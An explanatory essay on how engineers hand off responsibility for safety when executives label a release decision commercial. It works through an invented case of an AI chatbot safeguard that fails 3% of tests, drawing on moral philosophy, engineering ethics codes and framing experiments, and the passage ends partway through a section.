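# How engineers hand off responsibility for safety when leaders call a decision commercial

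## What it means to hand off responsibility for a safety decision

In most companies, managers and executives decide when a product goes on sale, not the engineers who build and test it. They weigh safety against cost, competitors and promises to customers. This arrangement is often sensible, but it makes it easy for an engineer who thinks the product is unsafe to regard the release as somebody else's decision. Engineers hand off responsibility when they stop seeing themselves as answerable for a safety outcome because someone else has made the decision or supposedly owns it. The claim at issue is that leaders cause this, intentionally or not, when they describe a choice with safety consequences as a business matter, and that engineers who accept the description then do less to prevent harm.

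In an invented case, a team at an AI company is testing a safeguard meant to stop a chatbot from helping people break into computer networks. It fails in 3% of the tests. The team reports the figure, and an executive answers that the launch date is a commercial call. That answer is a commercial label, meaning a leader's statement that a choice with safety consequences is a business, management or product decision. Nobody disputes the figure or tells the engineers to stop work on the safeguard. Still, the engineers turn to other tasks, no one mentions the figure again, and the product ships on schedule.

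The story so far is not enough to tell whether the engineers handed off responsibility, because "responsibility" can mean several things and people keep quiet for many reasons.

### Four senses of responsibility

Most modern attempts to distinguish the senses of "responsibility" go back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) takes four senses from him: causing an outcome, having the duties that come with a role, being liable in law, and being morally responsible. The philosopher Michael Davis counts nine. His *Ain't No One Here But Us Social Forces* (2010) splits Hart's idea of a role into the office a person holds (who is in charge) and the tasks a person has to do, a distinction that matters a lot for release decisions. Leaving aside legal liability, there are four senses to distinguish: having caused the outcome, having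 the duty to prevent it, having the authority to decide, and deserving blame.

Causation is the least demanding of these. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Many people can meet this test at once. If the safeguard fails to block a request and a hospital's network goes down as a result, the engineer who wrote the safeguard, the executive who set the date and the user who typed the request may all be causes, whatever the executive says about whose decision it was.

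Duties come with roles, and organisations can assign them well or badly. Porter and colleagues say a duty should be clear, achievable and suited to its context, and should not conflict with the person's other duties. In their example, which is close to the 3% case, nobody should task an engineer with delivering on time if that conflicts with the engineer's moral and legal duties to make the product acceptably safe. Authority is separate from duty, so an executive can be in charge of the launch date while the engineers still have the task of making the safeguard work.

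Blame has the most conditions. Porter and colleagues argue that a person deserves blame only if they were a cause of the outcome, could in practice have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or of the care that other people may expect. Davis denies that cause, choice and knowledge are strictly necessary. He treats them as considerations that strengthen or weaken the case for blame. His counterexample is a bystander who knowingly let a child drown when she could easily have saved the child. On his account, she caused nothing, but people still blame her. If he is right, an engineer who merely stayed silent cannot escape blame by arguing that silence causes nothing.

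By calling the launch date commercial, the executive claims authority over it but does not change whose actions cause the failures. The executive did not mention the duty to fix the safeguard, so it is unclear whether that duty has moved. As for blame, the engineers could foresee the failures better than anyone. They could not stop the launch, but they could choose what to write in the test report, whether to keep working on the safeguard and whether to object. Calling the date commercial does not settle the ethical question of how much blame should move up the hierarchy with authority.

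The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that people use "moral responsibility" to mean either that someone has an obligation or that they are properly accountable for what they did. So when an engineer says "that's not my responsibility", they may mean only "I don't get to decide", which is true and harmless, or "nobody can hold me to account for this". Only the second meaning is a handoff, and an interviewer who doesn't ask a follow-up question won't know which the engineer meant.

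*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants judged a developer similarly whether it had ignored evaluation results for profit or had never run the evaluations. But participants rated the developer as a whole, so the result does not show how people would divide blame between an executive and the engineers who work under them.

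### From the label to less safety work

The claim about commercial labels is really a chain of three links:

1. The label changes how engineers see the choice, so that they treat it as a matter of costs and dates.
2. Engineers who see it that way feel, or declare, less responsibility for the outcome.
3. Engineers who feel or declare less responsibility do less safety work, or object less.

Evidence for one link is not evidence for the others. For instance, experiments on business framing can show that a word changes how people choose without showing that anyone felt less responsible. What engineers feel can also differ from what they say. An engineer may tell a colleague "not my call" and still feel responsible, or may feel no responsibility but file an objection because the procedure requires one.

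It is also unclear whether calling a decision commercial causes engineers to hand off responsibility. An executive may use the label only once a dispute has started, and a team that has already stopped caring may welcome it. A fair test would compare the same choice with and without the label, and measure what people then do (tests run, defects reopened, objections recorded) as well as what they say.

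### How a label could have this effect

The psychologist Albert Bandura gave the best-known account of how people do harm without blaming themselves. He argued that people mostly keep to their moral standards because breaking them brings self-condemnation, but that they can prevent this self-condemnation in many ways. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) describes several, of which displacement of responsibility is the closest fit to the 3% case. People who displace responsibility attribute their own conduct to an authority's decision. Bandura's main evidence is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which the experimenter ordered participants to hurt another person and told them that he took full responsibility. Participants obeyed more when the authority was more legitimate and closer to them.

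Bandura points out that, unlike in Milgram's laboratory, superiors in ordinary working life rarely accept responsibility for harm openly. They approve it indirectly and take care not to learn too much. Similarly, the executive in the invented case claims the decision about the date but doesn't mention the failures. If displacement explains why engineers hand off responsibility, they would do so more readily when the executive says "I will answer for this", and less readily when the executive says "you will answer for the safeguard".

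Bandura also distinguishes duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions, and he thinks people can be very conscientious about the duty while feeling no accountability. Engineers who hand off responsibility might therefore still meet every deadline and document every test. They can also hand it to someone or something other than an executive. *No One to Blame* (2026), a framework that draws on interviews with practitioners, uses the term "accountability displacement" for the ways accountability shifts away from those who really bear responsibility. It lists people's habit of treating an AI system as an agent among the things that make the shift worse.

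Diffusion of responsibility can happen without an executive. When many people share in an act, each feels less responsible for it. Bandura attributes this partly to group decisions and partly to the division of labour, because people who do one routine piece of the work focus on doing it efficiently and lose sight of what the whole is for. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, supervisors set the strength of electric shocks (which nobody in fact received) either individually or as a group, and the groups chose stronger shocks. Diffusion could easily happen in the 3% case, where one engineer wrote the safeguard, another designed the tests and a third chose the pass mark. Philosophers call the matching difficulty of holding any one person responsible the problem of many hands. Diffusion should appear with or without a commercial label and grow with the number of people involved,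 so a study that compares a large team under a label with a small team under none could not separate the effect of the label from the effect of team size.

Bandura's remaining candidate is euphemistic labelling, the use of mild words for harmful acts. He cites an experiment in which people behaved more cruelly when the researchers gave aggressive acts a sanitised name. If this mechanism is at work, "keeping the launch date" should draw fewer objections than "releasing a safeguard that fails three times in a hundred", even if the same executive decides in both cases. "Commercial" is an awkward example of a euphemism, though, because it is also accurate, since launch dates do have commercial consequences.

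Most of Bandura's material concerns executions, massacres and arms dealing, which differ greatly from a software release. The harm in the 3% case is uncertain and nobody wants it, so engineers may have less self-blame to suppress. But Bandura finds that people harm others more easily when the suffering is distant and out of sight, as it is for most people who write software. He expects disengagement to be easiest for people in the middle of a hierarchy, who neither make the decision nor carry it out. That would make it easier for the team lead who passes the date down than for the engineer who has to switch the product on.

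Unlike these mechanisms, ethical fading keeps the engineer from seeing that something is wrong. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004), in *Ethical Fading*, proposed that people can lose sight of the moral side of a decision through self-deception, and they named euphemistic language and the slippery slope among the causes. Rees, Tenbrunsel and Bazerman (2019), in *Bounded Ethicality and Ethical Fading in Negotiations*, emphasised how a person frames the decision. If the frame leaves out ethical considerations, the person will not apply them, however much they value them at other times. In their account, fading is worst at the moment of action. People predict beforehand that they will behave well, and afterwards they remember behaving better than they did.

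An interviewer can distinguish displaced responsibility from ethical fading by asking an engineer what considerations went into the launch, without mentioning the 3%. An engineer who has displaced responsibility will bring up the 3% and say it was the executive's problem, while one for whom the ethical side has faded will talk about dates and customers, and may be startled when the 3% comes up. An engineer who says "that was a business decision, not mine" is conceding that there was something to answer for, so the ethical side has not faded completely.

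*Ethical Blindness* (Palazzo, Krings and Hoffrage, 2011) describes a similar state as unconscious, temporary and dependent on context. People often sense a tension at first, but it weakens in small steps as they get locked into one way of seeing the problem. So a team that shipped with a 1% failure rate last year and 2% in the spring should find 3% easier to accept. Because the state depends on context, engineers should become concerned again after changing jobs. The paper quotes Dennis Gioia on his role in the case of the Ford Pinto, a car with a dangerous fuel tank: "Why didn't I see the gravity of the problem and its ethical overtones?"

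Testimony of this kind is hard to weigh, because it is more comforting to believe that you missed a problem than that you saw it and said nothing. In one example from Rees and colleagues, a trader recalls that everyone knew Bernard Madoff's steady returns were statistically impossible, then adds, "You'd stop yourself from wondering." That sounds more like a decision not to look than a failure to see. Rees and colleagues also reinterpret earlier experiments without measuring awareness. In one, negotiators who stood to win $100 misrepresented their information more than those who stood to win $1, which fading and greed explain equally well.

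The last mechanism is a switch of roles. Many people have more than one occupational identity at work. Leavitt, Reynolds and colleagues (2012) argue in *Different hats, different obligations* that context activates one identity or another, each with its own sense of obligation to others. In a field study and two experiments with people who had two occupations, these obligations predictably influenced moral judgments at work. A famous example of a role switch is the manager who told a colleague to put on his "management hat" before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. If commercial labels work this way, they should work best on people who also have a management role, such as an engineering director, and poorly on a junior tester who has never managed anyone. Reminding people of their engineering role should also quickly revive their concern, whereas a reminder would not help if responsibility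 had been diffused through a large team.

### Other reasons for the same silence

The engineers in the 3% case may not have handed off responsibility at all, but stayed silent out of fear. Knoll, Götz and colleagues (2021), in *International Differences in Employee Silence Motives*, surveyed 8,222 people in 33 countries with a questionnaire that scores four motives for silence separately: fear, resignation, the wish to protect others, and self-interest. Fearful silence is associated with strong negative emotion and exhaustion, as one would expect of people who still feel responsible for the decision. Opening a dissent channel, a protected route for staff to take safety objections past their own managers, would test this explanation. If objections about the 3% then arrive, fear was holding them back. If none arrive, that is weaker evidence against fear, because staff may not trust the channel.

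None of the four motives is "I am not responsible for this". Someone who had handed off responsibility would have to choose another motive, most likely resignation, so this type of survey could misclassify handoffs.

Resignation is the belief that speaking up will make no difference. Knoll and colleagues liken it to learned helplessness, and it feels flatter than fear. A handoff, by contrast, is the belief that the executive is responsible for the outcome. One way to tell the two apart is to give engineers formal authority, held outside the commercial chain of command, to block or delay a release on safety grounds. Those who kept quiet because objecting seemed pointless would probably use it, and those who think the executive is responsible would probably not. The two beliefs may well merge over time, because it is uncomfortable to keep feeling responsible for an outcome one cannot affect.

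An engineer may also honestly doubt that a 3% failure rate is a problem. The figure is hard to judge without knowing how hard the tests were, what the failures let through, and whether there is another safeguard behind this one. The true rate is also uncertain, since three failures in 100 tests are compatible with anything from about 0.6% to 8.5% at 95% confidence. One way to rule out honest doubt is to record each engineer's private judgment before the executive speaks, because an engineer who already thought the safeguard was good enough has not handed anything off. Another check is to raise the failure rate to 30%. An engineer with honest doubts should then start to object, while one who has handed off the matter should be much slower to do so.

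Some engineers may also never have learned that they had a duty. *No One to Blame* reports from its interviews that the people building AI systems are unaware of existing professional standards, such as those of the engineering and computing societies. Engineers cannot disown a duty they have not heard of, and asking them about the relevant code would show whether they knew of it.

A reasonable division of labour is the hardest alternative to tell from a handoff, because in both the engineer reports the number and moves on to other work. Companies need someone to weigh a 3% failure rate against everything else, and an engineer who reopens every such decision is not obviously more responsible. When labour is properly divided, though, the engineers remain responsible for getting the figure right and making sure the executive understands it, and they would come back if it got worse. The executive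 knows about the 3% and has accepted it. An investigator can check this by asking each side separately who accepted the risk. If the engineers say the executive did, and the executive says engineering had cleared the safeguard, then the engineers have handed off responsibility without the executive accepting it.

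## Whether "it was a business decision" excuses the engineer

Even if the engineers in the 3% case did hand off responsibility, they may have been right to. If the launch really was the executive's decision, it is not obvious what the engineers are still responsible for.

### The case for the excuse

The engineers know one component well, but the executive may know things they don't. A second safeguard may catch most of what theirs misses. The version customers use today may have no safeguard, so each week of delay would leave hospitals more exposed than a launch would. An engineer who blocked the release because of the 3% figure alone could easily do harm.

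The company's owners have also given the executive a mandate to trade cost, schedule and risk against each other, and they can dismiss an executive who does it badly. Nobody gave the engineers this job, and they would probably do it differently. The textbook *Engineering Ethics* (Harris, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) describes managers as weighing all considerations against each other, whereas engineers tend to insist on a minimum of safety and quality before anything else counts.

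Giving every specialist a veto would not work either. If 20 specialists could each stop a release, and each wrongly stopped 5% of the good ones, only about 36% of good releases would get through. (This assumes that they make their mistakes independently. If they tended to object to the same releases, more would get through.)

Finally, it seems unfair to blame people for what they cannot control. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* argues that AI researchers often have no institutional means of influencing how others deploy their work, so their ethical responsibility exceeds their practical control. The paper proposes protecting researchers' ability to contest or refuse uses of their work, which suggests that the lack of control is a problem to fix as well as an excuse.

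### The case against it

These are good reasons for giving someone other than the engineers the final say, but they don't free the engineers of all responsibility. Suppose the executive had told them to write that the safeguard passed every test. An engineer who complied would be lying, and both the engineer and the executive would be guilty.

Engineers have also taken on duties to people outside the company. The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers requires them to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". An employer cannot waive that duty, because it protects the public. Harris and colleagues write that engineers have a dual loyalty, to the organisation and to the profession.

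So "it was a business decision" excuses only some of what engineers do. How much it excuses in the 3% case depends on which decisions were the executive's to make.

### Engineering decisions and management decisions

Harris and colleagues offer a test for this. A proper engineering decision is one that engineers should make, or that professional engineering standards should at least govern, for either of two reasons:

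1. it involves technical matters that call for engineering expertise; or
2. it falls within the ethical standards of engineering codes, especially those that oblige engineers to protect public health and safety.

A proper management decision is one that managers should make, or that management considerations should at least govern. It has to meet both of these conditions:

1. it involves factors that bear on the organisation's well-being, such as cost, scheduling, marketing, and employee morale or welfare; and
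2. it does not force engineers or other professionals into "unacceptable compromises with their own technical or ethical standards".

Harris and colleagues imagine an engineer choosing between two valves for a chemical plant. If valve B fails the minimum specifications and has already contributed to fatal accidents, while valve A is excellent and costs 5% more, the decision should rest on engineering considerations. If the valves are equally good and safe but B is 15% cheaper and arrives sooner, managers should choose, though they should still ask the engineers for advice. But if A is slightly more reliable and B is 10% cheaper and quicker to get, Harris and colleagues think reasonable people could disagree about who should decide.

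In the 3% case, "the launch date is a commercial call" runs at least four questions together.

The size of the risk is an engineering question, so an executive can pay for more tests but has no authority over the results. If the product receives 10,000 requests a month for help with breaking into networks and fails to refuse 3% of them, it answers 300. If the 3% estimate comes from only 100 tests, the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 850. The rate per request may also mislead a manager, because people can try again. Someone who tries ten wordings of a request has about a 26% chance of getting at least one answer, if the attempts are independent.

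*Is the risk tolerable?* The test is less clear here. The answer affects public safety, so the question meets the second criterion for an engineering decision. It also affects cost and schedule, which makes this a management decision too unless the compromise is unacceptable. In the easy valve case, a minimum specification settled whether the compromise was acceptable, but the professional codes set no maximum failure rate for a chatbot's safeguards. If the company had committed to a 1% limit before testing, the engineers could show that the launch would break it. Without a limit, they can only argue that their judgment is better than the executive's.

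The risk falls mostly on hospitals and other owners of networks, many of whom have never bought the product or agreed to anything. That is a reason for caution, but engineers have no more right than executives to consent on a hospital's behalf. Harris and colleagues assume for their test that every decision belongs either to engineers or to managers, but this one may belong to neither.

*When should the product ship?* This is a management decision if the engineers and the executive have settled the other questions. The executive doesn't need an engineer's permission to launch on Tuesday rather than Friday. But if a Tuesday launch leaves no time to repair the safeguard, whoever picks the date is also deciding whether the risk is tolerable, and calling that part a business decision is misleading.

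The hardest problem for the test is the word "unacceptable". Harris and colleagues deliberately leave it undefined because they doubt that any definition would settle the controversial cases. If engineers decide what is unacceptable, they get a veto over anything that touches safety, and if managers decide, the condition hardly constrains them. Harris and colleagues say it is unclear that engineers should prevail when they want much more than acceptable safety. But in discussing the Challenger launch, they deny that a lack of firm numbers is enough to turn an engineering decision into a management one. So the executive could not claim the right to decide the question of risk merely because 100 tests are too few to settle it.

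### Many hands

Even if the engineers did something wrong, so did other people. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about governments, named this the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* that the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone collectively, distort the idea of responsibility. An engineer who says "it was a business decision" is blaming whoever is at the top.

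Thompson (2017) would judge each person separately. *Designing Responsibility* holds people responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions were a cause of it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Thompson interprets both excuses narrowly. Deliberate or negligent ignorance is no excuse, so an executive who avoided reading the test report could not plead ignorance later. As for compulsion, officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they did not choose the options they had. That limits what we can blame them for, but we still have to ask what those options were.

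Describing the outcome narrowly also makes it easier to identify who is responsible, as *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) points out. It may be impossible to say who caused "the attack on the hospital", but it is much easier to say who wrote a report that gave the average failure rate and left out that nearly all the failures involved one type of request.

Thompson concedes that even after everyone has received the blame they deserve, the harm from a large organisational failure can exceed anything those individuals did. He therefore wants organisations to name people who must watch for faults in how the organisation works and get them corrected. In the 3% case, such a person would have to answer for a procedure that lets someone end discussion of a failed test by mentioning the launch date.

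The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computing was making accountability even harder. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits the four barriers she described and applies them to machine learning. She adopted an account of blame in which a person is to blame for harm if their faulty action caused it. When a system is the work of many hands, it is hard to see who caused the harm. When developers treat bugs as unavoidable, it is hard to see that anyone was at fault. Blaming the computer hides the people who should answer for the harm, and software owners use their terms of service to keep ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

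All four could come up in the 3% case. The second is a poor excuse here because the engineers measured the failures before launch, so any fault lies in what people did once they knew. It is still the most tempting of the four because every model does fail sometimes.

Kiener (2024) argues in *AI and Responsibility* that even engineers who did everything they should have, and deserve no blame, could still owe people an answer. On his view, a person is morally answerable for harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they were not at fault. His example is a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to say that the death had nothing to do with him, and the parents may ask him to explain himself. Kiener admits that most philosophers do not recognise this as a genuine form of moral responsibility. But if he is right,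 many people at the AI company are answerable to the hospital at the same time, and "it was a business decision" is a bad answer from any of them. An engineer could at least say, "We told the executive about the 3%, and this is why we thought that was enough."

### The excuses of AI developers

Griffin, Green and Welie (2025) argue in *Excuses, excuses* that AI developers are central to the business and science of AI but marginal as moral agents, and that this is morally unjustifiable. They draw on two philosophers to work out what a good developer would be, then use the work of Thompson and Nissenbaum to examine the excuses developers give in existing studies.

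The philosopher Arthur Applbaum writes about adversary roles, such as that of a trial lawyer, in which people act against others' interests as part of a contest that is supposed to serve everyone in the end. He denies that a role can make an act permissible just by renaming it. A lawyer who deceives a jury has still deceived people, even if the profession calls it advocacy. Similarly, competition between AI companies may benefit the public overall, but calling a launch "competing" does not change its effect on a hospital that isn't part of the competition.

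The other is Alasdair MacIntyre. In a 1999 essay he imagined a German railway official who scheduled trains and had learned to take no interest in what they carried. In wartime some of the trains carried Jews to extermination camps. Afterwards the official says it was not for someone in his position to know. MacIntyre rejects this excuse because he thinks moral agents must be able to question the limits of their own roles. Devdiscourse's *‘Problem of many hands’ shields AI developers from blame*, a news summary of the paper, gives three conditions that Griffin and her co-authors draw from him. Developers must see themselves as more than their roles, have a moral community to talk to, and work somewhere that makes ethical action possible. The results were mixed on all three. Some developers had strong convictions, but many lacked colleagues they could consult or feared retaliation.

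The strength of the excuse depends partly on the employer, who largely controls the last two conditions. If a company punishes objections, its engineers are less to blame for staying silent and the company is more to blame.

Devdiscourse lists four excuses that the paper rejects: developers intended the system only for proper use, could not have known how people would use it, had to follow instructions, or could not have prevented harms that come with progress anyway. The first two are weak in the 3% case, where the safeguard exists because the company expects misuse. Griffin and her co-authors reply to the third that developers often have discretion over things like model parameters and performance thresholds. This seems right, but it makes developers responsible only for how they use that discretion, not for the launch. They reply to the fourth that if some harm is inevitable, there is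 all the more reason to reduce it.

Griffin and her colleagues interviewed 40 developers for *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers*. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she says that companies or their chief executives, not developers, should bear legal liability, but that developers should have to account for their own choices.

### "If I refuse, someone else will do it"

Suppose the company will not launch until an engineer signs a statement that the safeguard is ready. One engineer thinks it isn't, but expects a colleague to sign if she refuses. If there is a 90% chance that the colleague would sign, her refusal prevents only a tenth of the expected harm. Refusing might even increase the harm if the colleague is less careful and doesn't mention the type of request that causes most of the failures. Or it might prevent more of the harm if finding another signatory takes two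 weeks and someone repairs the safeguard in the meantime. These are factual questions, and engineers who argue that someone else would sign anyway should have some idea of the answers.

The argument that someone else would have signed is therefore a good one about how much harm she can prevent, but Thompson explains why it doesn't excuse her. If five engineers could sign, each can truthfully say that one of the other four would have done it. If that excuses one of them, it excuses them all, and then nobody is responsible for the signature even though one of them gave it. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other sufficient act been present. Her signature passes that test however many colleagues would also have signed.

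How much it matters that someone else would do the work depends on why one thinks engineers should speak up. Harris and colleagues compare two theories of whistleblowing. Richard De George holds that employees are obliged to go public only if they have documented evidence that would convince an impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity will prevent serious harm. An engineer whose refusal or warning would change nothing therefore has no obligation. Michael Davis bases the obligation on complicity. He holds that employees must reveal what they know if they justifiably and correctly believe that the organisation is doing serious wrong and that their own work will contribute to it unless they speak. On that view, it makes no difference that someone else would have done the work. Harris and colleagues think De George's conditions are too demanding and Davis undervalues preventing harm.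 They would combine the concerns of preventing harm and avoiding complicity.

I think combining them gives roughly the right result for the engineer. Being replaceable weakens the case for giving up her career, because she would lose a lot and protect few people. She still should not sign a false statement, because being replaceable doesn't make it true.

A better argument for staying is "I will do it more safely than my replacement would". Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job developing them. If he declines, the job will go to someone who would pursue the work with more zeal. Williams objected to utilitarianism partly because it makes it so obvious that George should take the job. He thought this left out the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do. An engineer who stays because she would be safer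 than her replacement takes on the burden of showing, after a year, that something is safer because she was there.

### What the engineer owes after losing the argument

Once the executive has heard the engineers and decided to launch, the engineers do not have to keep reopening the argument. But they still have several duties under the professional codes. The table compares these duties in the codes of the NSPE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

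| | NSPE | IEEE | ACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate record | Make truthful reports that include all relevant information | Be honest and realistic in claims and estimates | Give objective evaluations and disclose limitations and potential problems |
| Objection and escalation | If overruled where life or property is in danger, notify the employer and any other appropriate authority | Promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public | Report signs of risk; if leaders do not act, whistleblowing may be necessary |
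| Refusal | Do not sign or seal plans that breach engineering standards | No specific rule | Use ethical judgment in deciding whether to work on an assignment |
| Exit | Withdraw if the employer insists on such a breach | No specific rule | No specific rule |

The NSPE code is the most demanding, but some of its rules are hard to apply to software. The rule on refusal and exit, quoted in NSPE (2018), covers plans that do not conform to "applicable engineering standards", and no such standard existed in the 3% case. The rule is also written for licensed engineers, who have a seal to withhold. The ACM code fits software work better but leaves more to the individual's judgment, and it warns that misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful.

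Keeping an accurate record is the easiest of these duties, and neglecting it is the hardest to excuse. The record should state the failure rate, the number of tests, which kinds of request got through and who accepted the risk. Harris and colleagues recommend written records of complaints partly because they may matter in court. Records also help at the next release, when new staff may otherwise mistake 3% for the normal failure rate.

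Engineers should take the objection to someone who can act on it. They should state what would change their minds and what would lead them to raise the objection again, such as a failure rate of 6% after launch.

Escalation is for serious dangers that the employer will not deal with. NSPE's ethics board considered a case in which a public works director who was not an engineer had reopened a bridge with two extra piles under it and a five-ton weight limit. An engineer saw that log trucks and tankers were crossing the bridge and that it was moving significantly. The board decided that he should have immediately pressed his supervisor to enforce the limit and, if that failed, gone to state or federal transport officials, among others. His duty didn't depend on having made the original decision. The danger from the safeguard is less certain and less visible than a moving bridge, so the engineers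 would need to be more careful before going outside the company. It may also be less clear whom to tell.

Refusing to certify is narrower than refusing to work. An engineer can honestly sign a statement that the safeguard failed three of 100 tests but decline to sign one calling it safe for release.

Leaving requires the greatest sacrifice, and it may remove the person who understands the problem best. The law may not help much either. According to Harris and colleagues, US courts have protected some employees who refused to break the law, but generally not those who merely disagreed with their employer's judgment. Griffin told Maastricht University that some developers instead do a deliberately bad job or claim that an unethical request is technically impossible. These responses are understandable, but they leave a false record and deprive the company of an honest objection.

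Whether the engineer has to leave depends mostly on what the job now requires. Harris and colleagues borrow two examples from the philosopher A. David Kline. One tobacco researcher follows instructions to produce a misleading analysis showing that smoking is not addictive. Another reports that it is addictive, and the company ignores the finding and tells the public the opposite. Kline thinks only the first researcher is complicit. An engineer who reported the 3% accurately and then moved to other work is much like the second researcher. If the next assignment is to drop the hardest tests until the figure falls to 1%, the engineer should refuse, and leave if the company insists.

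## Experiments on business framing and management roles

Whether the engineers in the 3% case have a good excuse is a separate question from whether the executive's words changed what they did. Psychologists have studied the second question in two ways. Some have looked at what happens when people see a choice as a matter of business rather than ethics. Others have varied which job people with two jobs have in mind.

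Weber, Kopelman and Messick, in *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*, use an idea from the organisation theorist James March that applies to both business framing and management roles. People making a decision ask themselves, sometimes without noticing, "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" An engineering director's answer could change if a launch date is called commercial, because the situation seems different, or if the director is told to think like a manager, because that changes who "a person like me" is.

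### Weak fines and cheating

*Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (Tenbrunsel and Messick, 1999) reports three studies of how surveillance and penalties affect cooperation. *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* (Kopelman, Weber and Messick, 2002) describes the task as a hypothetical decision about pollution. Participants could keep or break an agreement to reduce emissions, and some faced a possible fine for breaking it.

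In the first two studies, people cooperated less under weak sanctions than under none. People who simply weighed costs against gains would not do this, because even a small and unlikely fine makes cheating a little less profitable.

Tenbrunsel and Messick explain the result with two effects. The signalling effect is that a fine changes how people see the decision. Without a fine, they tend to ask whether they have a duty to cut emissions, and with one they are more likely to ask whether it pays. The processing effect is that only people who see a business decision go on to consider how strong the sanction is. Suppose cutting emissions would cost a firm $100,000. If the firm cheats and has a 10% chance of paying a $50,000 fine, the expected fine is $5,000 and cheating pays. If the chance is 80% and the fine is $200,000, the expected fine is $160,000 and cheating doesn't pay. Someone who thinks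 it is wrong to break the agreement doesn't need to do either calculation.

A weak fine can therefore increase cheating overall. For example, suppose 6% of people who see an ethical decision cheat, compared with 56% of those who see a business decision. If a weak fine cuts the share of people who see an ethical decision from 80% to 40%, total cheating rises from 16% to 36%. The third study found that strong sanctions reduced cheating only among people who saw the decision as a business one, which supported the processing effect.

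The fine, not anything a leader said, made people see pollution as a business matter. So in the 3% case, a small internal penalty for missing a safety target could on its own have the same effect as the executive calling the decision commercial.

Not all later experiments found that penalties drive out ethics. In one on conservation, people felt guiltier about failing to cooperate when there was a formal sanctioning system, and they disapproved more of others who failed. Evidently, a penalty can also lead people to see something as wrong. A survey experiment found little evidence that paying to pollute makes pollution seem less bad.

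### The 94% and 44% figures

The Dish's *Ethics In Business* (2011) quotes Tenbrunsel as writing that more than 94% of people behaved ethically when they saw a decision through an ethical frame, but only about 44% did when they saw the same decision through a business frame. She was writing about the Challenger launch. In *Launching Into Unethical Behavior* (2011), Tenbrunsel and Bazerman also used the launch to introduce the ideas in their book *Blind Spots*.

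Tenbrunsel doesn't say in the quoted passage which experiment the figures come from. They probably come from the pollution studies, because participants there both reported what kind of decision they faced and chose whether to cooperate. According to *It's Just Business* (Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann, 2021), participants could call the decision business, ethical, legal, environmental, personal or something else, and 96% chose business or ethical.

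Tenbrunsel and Messick measured how people framed the decision but did not assign the frames. In their results, 94% of the people who called the decision ethical cooperated, against 44% of those who called it a business decision. This contrast is hard to interpret, because people who were going to cheat anyway may have preferred to call the decision a business one. Suppose that 69 out of 100 people would cooperate and 31 would cheat, whatever they called the decision. If 47 of the cooperators and three of the cheats call it ethical, then 94% of the people with an ethical frame cooperate. The other 50 people call it a business decision, and 22 of them, or 44%, cooperate. These percentages match the study's, even though the frame had no effect on anyone's choice in this example.

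Some evidence suggests that people differ in this way. Kopelman and colleagues describe work by Liebrand and others in which people who mainly sought their own gain judged behaviour by whether it worked, while cooperative people judged it by whether it was good or bad. If engineers differ in the same way, some would see a launch as a business matter before any executive spoke.

### Calling the task business

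In 1999, Batson and Moran tested whether a label affects cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do badly if neither cooperates. They described the game to some people as a "Business Transaction Study" and to others as a "Social Exchange Study". According to Kopelman and colleagues, people cooperated more in the social exchange version.

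This is fairly close to what the executive does in the 3% case, because someone in charge names the task and the payoffs stay the same. But the instructions also included business examples in one version and non-economic examples in the other, so the versions differed by more than a word. Batson and Moran also found that creating empathy for the other player increased cooperation under either description.

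A study by Elliot and colleagues produced a larger contrast. Participants read news briefs about either entrepreneurial or cooperative business strategies, thought of successful examples, and then played a game in which they could contribute to a common good. The entrepreneurial group cooperated in about 39% of the rounds and the cooperative group in 75%. Both groups had read about business, so the difference seems to depend on what people think good business involves. An engineer at a company that has always described safety as part of the product might understand "commercial call" differently from one at a company that talks only about beating its competitors.

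Larrick and Blount found that the choice of verb can change how people play a game. They compared two games with the same underlying structure. In one, the second player could "accept or reject" what the first player left, and in the other the second player could "claim" it. With "claim", second players were more willing to take whatever was left, and first players left them more.

How people are told they got a privileged position can also change how they use it. Samuelson and Allison told every participant that they would be the first of six people to take from a shared pool, but varied the explanation. People told they had won a coin toss or done best on a test took nearly 50% more than people told they had got the position in a less familiar way, such as having a birthday close to a randomly chosen date. The explanation made no difference when overuse would leave everyone with nothing,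 but when people could keep whatever they took, those with a familiar justification took nearly twice as much as the others. By analogy, "this is my call" would most influence an executive's own conduct when other people suffer the consequences of a mistake, as hospitals do in the 3% case.

Kouchaki, Smith-Crowe and colleagues (2013), in *Seeing green*, used a subtler method called priming, in which researchers expose people to a cue and measure its influence on a later choice. The cues were reminders of money, such as images and scrambled phrases. In the first of four studies, people who had seen them were more likely than a control group to report unethical intentions. In the second, they were more likely to adopt a business frame. The researchers concluded that mere exposure to money leads people to think narrowly about costs and benefits. The evidence for money priming has weakened since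 2013, but if the conclusion holds, an executive who displays a revenue forecast next to the 3% figure could have the same effect as one who calls the date commercial.

### Assigning people a business or an ethical frame

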